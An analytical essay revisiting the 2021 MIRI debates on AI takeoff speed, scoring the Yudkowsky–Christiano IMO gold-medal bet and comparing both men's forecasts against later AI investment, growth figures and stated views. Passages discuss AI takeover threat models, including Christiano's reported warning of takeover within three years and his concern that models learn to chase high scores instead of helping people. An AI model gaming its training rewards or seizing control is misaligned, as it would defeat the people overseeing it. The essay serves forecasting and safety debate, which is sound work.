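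He thought the developers might get what they wanted even from a general AI if the test environment matched the training environment exactly, nothing the AI did there could harm anyone, the training rewarded everything the developers wanted, and the AI didn't exceed human-level general intelligence. But he thought no known task that could save the world met those conditions.

Alexander suggested that even fairly weak AIs trained in this way would be more like the laser. Yudkowsky answered that programs like AlphaGo are more consequentialist than humans are most of the time, because they rely heavily on tree search, in which a program explores many continuations and favors the moves that turn out well. But he said that GPT-2 was, as far as he knew, far less consequentialist than a human.

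The remark about GPT-2 puzzled Alexander. He said GPT-2's only "goal" was surely to imitate text, which it did very consistently. Yudkowsky replied that a blender may be very good at blending apples without having a goal of doing so. He would suspect it had one if it spat out oranges, pushed itself off the counter, broke into wherever the apples were and blended them, and did this in different houses from different starting points. He thought GPT-2 very probably didn't search for ways to reach a preferred result, but added that nobody knew what was going on inside it.

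In January Alexander had told readers that both debaters used "consequentialist" to mean "agent-like". His question about GPT-2 treated reliable performance as a kind of goal, which suggests that he still hadn't fully grasped what they meant. Yudkowsky's test was whether a system would find another route when something blocked the first one.

Yudkowsky's remark about AlphaGo is even harder to reconcile with the January post, where chess engines were Alexander's standard example of an AI that isn't an agent. When Alexander asked what AlphaGo was missing, Yudkowsky called it "relatively narrowly consequentialist". Alexander then asked whether AlphaGo was about as consequentialist as a system with its general abilities could be, so by then he was treating the two as separate. Yudkowsky answered with a drawn-out "maybe". He said that an enormous computer that matched AlphaGo by brute-force search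 alone would be a purer consequentialist about the same narrow game, and that AlphaGo is a weak consequentialist mostly because its goal is so limited.

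## What readers took from the retellings and how the predictions fared, 2022 to 2026

Readers who hadn't seen the logs couldn't correct Alexander as Yudkowsky and Ngo had corrected Shah, so some of them took his version for the debate itself. The Effective Altruism Forum post on technology forecasting and gradualism is an example. Its author discovered the MIRI conversations through Alexander's April post, found it "incredibly clear and informative", and wrote a similar summary of another log for a competition at UC Berkeley in 2022.

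The author says that the opening account of Christiano and Yudkowsky's dispute follows Alexander. It quotes Alexander's example of a company without a sales department to explain Christiano's view. Like Alexander's retelling, it uses an argument from 2018 as Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky on self-improvement. It also uses OpenAI's Codex to illustrate Christiano's argument. The author doesn't mention that this example was Alexander's guess at what Christiano might say. The omission did little harm, because Christiano had talked about coding assistants in the chat.

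For the rest of the post, the author worked from the log and added evidence that Alexander lacked. The research group AI Impacts had looked at 38 technological trends and found ten large, robust jumps. It had sought out trends likely to contain jumps, so its results don't show how common they are. A reader who tried to estimate that got 24%. Shah thought the figure for AI should be much lower, perhaps 5%. These numbers are more useful than another analogy for judging Christiano's claim about slightly worse versions.

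A forum link post reduced the April retelling to key quotations and gave it the wrong date. Alexander had already merged sentences from 2013, 2018 and 2021 into one exchange, and the link post's cuts made it even harder for readers to tell who had answered whom.

### A gold medal "before 2025"

Both debaters gave a probability for one event that has since been settled, an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). School students at the IMO attempt six problems in two sessions of four and a half hours each, and about 8% of them win gold. In November 2021, a reader told Yudkowsky that Metaculus forecasters gave an AI about an 8% chance of winning gold by 2025. He doubled it and put his own probability at "at least 16%".

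Christiano began at 4%. He went through ten years of past papers and found that four correct answers were sometimes enough for gold. He could imagine a machine winning gold in two of those years, and thought four more were "tough but possible". He raised his estimate to 8% for a gold and kept 4% for solving the hardest problem. A reader suggested that Yudkowsky find something he thought more likely than not. Yudkowsky answered that this would be very hard because "the Future isn't that easy to predict".

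Christiano (2022) set out the terms that February in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The bet was for credit as a forecaster, not money. Christiano's wording differed slightly from Yudkowsky's, and Alexander's differed from both.

| Whose wording | What had to happen | Does the July 2025 contest count? |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | An AI built before the contest earns gold, within the time limits, in one of the years 2022 to 2025 | Yes |
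| Yudkowsky | The technical capability exists by the end of 2025 | Yes |
| Alexander | An AI wins gold "before 2025" | No |

Alexander's phrase on Astral Codex Ten seems to be an abbreviation, but it reverses the result if read literally, because no AI reached gold until July 2025. Manifold's prediction market on the question, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, had the same problem. Its title included "by 2025" until July 2024, when the people running the market changed it to "by the end of 2025".

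### Silver, then gold

In July 2024, Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* presented two specialized systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2. Together they solved four of the six problems and scored 28 of 42 points, but they took far longer than contestants are allowed. Christiano had said in advance that a silver wouldn't change his mind, because he had thought it much more likely than a gold.

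AlphaProof solved problem 6, usually the hardest. But Christiano's rule used problem 3 instead whenever problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things. That was the case in 2024, and AlphaProof did not solve problem 3.

A few days before the 2025 contest, the chance of a gold stood at 45% on the market. Christiano posted detailed terms there. The AI could write its proofs in ordinary language or in a formal one, but it had to finish each day's problems in 4.5 hours and would get no partial credit. A company could mark its own AI's work if the marking looked defensible, but it couldn't make a hundred attempts and report the best.

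OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores that month. Each company's model solved the first five problems but not the sixth, and scored 35 points, exactly the threshold for gold. Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced Google's result in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. According to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025), only Google had officially entered, and the IMO certified its score. OpenAI had three former medalists mark its model's proofs.

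The mathematician Terence Tao warned that results like these depend heavily on the conditions. A team could give its AI hints, let several copies work together, or submit only the best of many answers. Google had given its model general hints and a collection of good solutions to other problems. Christiano's terms covered some of these conditions, but nobody outside OpenAI could check all the details of its attempt.

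Christiano accepted the result, according to a later comment under his 2022 post, which says that the market resolved to yes "with Paul confirming". He was still right about the hardest problem, since neither model solved problem 6, and *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* therefore describes the outcome as not "super clear cut". Yudkowsky had written on the market's page that he expected he and Christiano would work out how the debate had settled, and hoped they would write it up, but no such account has turned up.

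### What one gold is worth

Yudkowsky won without having expected a gold. He had thought there was up to an 84% chance that it wouldn't happen, and Christiano had thought 92%. Once Christiano had posted his terms, he treated Yudkowsky's figure as exactly 16%. The standard way to score two such forecasts is to divide the probabilities they gave to what happened:

gold: 0.16 / 0.08 = 2, or log₂ 2 = 1 bit for Yudkowsky

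no gold: 0.92 / 0.84 ≈ 1.095, or log₂ 1.095 ≈ 0.13 bits for Christiano

To use this result, multiply the odds you gave to one forecaster over the other by the first number in each case.

| Weight on Yudkowsky beforehand | After a gold | If there had been no gold |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 9% |
| 25% | 40% | 23% |
| 50% | 67% | 48% |

Somebody who trusted Christiano three times as much as Yudkowsky should still trust him somewhat more. Even this overstates the effect on their theories of takeoff, because neither man used his theory to derive his number. Yudkowsky doubled a figure somebody had given him, and Christiano looked at old exam papers. After a reader objected, Christiano moved the suggestion about weights to a footnote and agreed that it would be reasonable not to change one's mind much. The reader would have multiplied the odds by about 1.05, which raises a probability of 50%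 to 51%.

Yudkowsky had said that $10 trillion of spending on AI would be perhaps 20 times as likely on Christiano's view as on his own. Such spending would therefore be 4.3 bits of evidence for Christiano's view, enough to outweigh four olympiad golds.

Christiano said in 2022 that a gold might move him from a 30% to a 50% chance of a "hard", or fast, takeoff. That multiplies the odds by 7/3, slightly more than the score above. He thought a gold would show that progress depended on social facts and engineering effort rather than on "a slow march" of larger models. But he also wrote that the contest had little bearing on whether crowded fields progress smoothly, since few people had been working on theorem-proving. The post doesn't show that he is now at 50%, because he would change his mind less if the AI couldn't do the hardest problems, and it couldn't.

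The test was also noisy. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the American team. The five problems the models solved were rated between 5 and 25, and the sixth was rated 50. Only one other olympiad since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or below. Google's model had already solved a problem rated 30 from an American contest that spring, so Epoch AI saw the gold as progress in reliability more than in ability.

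Christiano had worried about this kind of luck. Just before the contest, he estimated that an AI that could solve only the types of problem that suit machines would win gold in 10% to 20% of years. He thought a traditional theorem-prover might do it, and that a language model was very unlikely to solve hard combinatorics problems. Language models did win gold, but the problem they failed to solve was hard combinatorics. He also admitted that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of his expectations.

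Most forecasters had been further off than either man. The median forecast for a gold was 2043 in July 2021, 2029 a year later and 2026 by July 2024. A silver had come first, so the gold wasn't a jump in Yudkowsky's sense, even though forecasters were slow to expect it.

### Tools that became agents

The olympiad also gives some evidence on the January retelling, which Alexander organized around the distinction between tools and agents. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 were tools by his definition. A year later, general language models did better. The announcement quoted in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* credits "general-purpose reinforcement learning" and more computing time per problem. But specialized systems hadn't reached their limit either, since one from the startup Harmonic, which writes formal proofs as AlphaProof does, solved the same five problems as the general models.

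Ngo had predicted that AIs would become superhuman at proving theorems while still far from fully general. Yudkowsky had allowed that much of this could happen, and that an AI might even prove the Riemann hypothesis before the world ended. AI success in mathematics therefore isn't evidence for one view over the other.

In a comment under OpenAI's announcement, one reader suggested that language models might for a time be good at mathematics but not at acting as agents, and that people could use them then to speed up alignment theory. Yudkowsky had told Ngo he would switch to this kind of research if anyone could name a pivotal act that required only theorems. Another reader liked the idea but, like Yudkowsky, didn't know which theorems to ask for.

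If there was such a period, it was short. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in October 2025. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that its model had reached 41.3%.

Alexander's "strong answer" to people who wanted to build only tools was that somebody would build an agent anyway. This has held up well, since the leading companies all did. His story about GPT-∞ has held up less well as an account of how it would happen. In the story, gradient descent connects a hidden agent to the output by accident, but developers instead connected language models to browsers, email and programming tools, and trained them with rewards for finishing tasks. This is much closer to Yudkowsky's "outer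 shell command", which a person adds on purpose.

Ngo's record is mixed. He thought the most dangerous kind of training, which rewards AIs for achieving long-term goals, was a long way off, but companies have moved toward it faster than he expected. His hopes also depended on a "half-capable" period in which people could practice alignment, and they have had a few years of that. But Yudkowsky never ruled out such a period, and it counts for much less if people don't do the alignment work during it.

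### Trillions of dollars and ordinary growth

In the April retelling, Alexander only briefly covered Christiano's point about how much money would go into AI, but in late 2026 it looks like Christiano's best. Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026) that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. In 2021 Christiano had guessed that the world spent about $110 billion a year on AI and hardware research. Borrowing and research spending are different things, but the change in scale is clear.

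Yudkowsky thought that investors would put in trillions only if AI could earn enormous profits, and that regulators would mostly prevent such profits. Investors have put in a great deal before the profits arrived. The Bank of England warned that share prices depend on AI delivering those profits. The early investment counts against Yudkowsky's forecast, though perhaps not by the full factor of 20, since the total hasn't been shown to reach $10 trillion. His other threshold was $50 billion for a single AGI project. The bond figure doesn't show whether any project has reached that threshold either, because it covers several companies whose data centers also do other work.

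The two men had also discussed larger sums under the 2022 post. Yudkowsky listed spending $10 trillion to train one AI model as more likely if Christiano's view was right than if his own was. Christiano replied that he didn't expect that either until after people had faced the danger from AI, and that he would rather bet on training runs costing $1 billion. Christiano's own figure of $10 trillion was for the whole effort. He added that evidence usually leaves a worldview "modestly undermined" rather than refuted.

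Economic growth, which Christiano chose as his measure in 2018, has so far looked more like Yudkowsky's forecast. The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centers had raised American output by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. He called the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large". A four-year doubling of world output would require growth of about 19% a year.

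Neither a four-year nor a one-year doubling has happened, so Christiano's criterion for a slow takeoff is still undecided. The low figures don't refute him, because he never said the fast growth would begin by 2026. But AI can now do much more than it could in 2021, with little effect on the economy. Yudkowsky expected this, though he gave regulation as the main reason, and Furman's figures don't show whether regulation is the cause.

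In the comments on the 2022 post, Christiano had offered to bet on fast growth before the end of the world. For example, Yudkowsky might win if output grew by 50% in one year after growing by less than 10% the year before. Christiano found these terms "kind of unsatisfying" because they would pay Yudkowsky only when everyone was about to die.

### Where the four men stand now

Alexander (2026) listed his views in *My AI Opinions* that June because somebody had misinterpreted them. He defined AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge work jobs, and gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The 18-year range reflects his uncertainty about when AGI will arrive, not how long he expects takeoff to last. He thought AI was in a sense already smart enough, but still "unagentic", confused and prone to making things up. So the distinction he built the January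 retelling on still matters to him, now as a way to describe what AI lacks.

Yudkowsky gives his recent position in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Soares, which Alexander reviewed in *Book Review* (2025). In one of the book's parables, gods compete through the species they made. The whale-god objects that humans don't have the largest brains, and the hominid-god answers, "It's not all about size". Yudkowsky made the same argument to Cotra about elephants in 2021, so he seems to have kept at least that part of his case for sudden gains.

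Alexander also reports that MIRI wants an immediate ban on research into making AI more capable, and doesn't expect a warning clear enough to justify waiting. He guesses that MIRI puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 95% to 99%, while his own estimate is below 25%. Someone could hold either estimate and expect a slow takeoff, since both concern the likelihood of catastrophe rather than the speed of takeoff.

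No statement from Ngo in 2026 on tools, agents or the speed of takeoff has turned up.

Christiano told a Toronto audience in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported that month in *'Sock puppets'*. He was worried that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people. He could hold this view and still disagree with Yudkowsky about takeoff, since he thought in 2018 that AI could be dangerous at any speed.

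Christiano's timescale for a takeover is hard to reconcile with the ample warning that Alexander's readers might expect from a slow takeoff. A four-year doubling of world output that ends by November 2029 must have begun by November 2025. If output grew by about 3% in the first of those years, it would have to grow by about 25% in each of the other three. Otherwise, a takeover on Christiano's timescale would come before the doubling that was supposed to precede the dramatic changes. His criterion for a slow takeoff could still be met afterward, with AIs running the economy.
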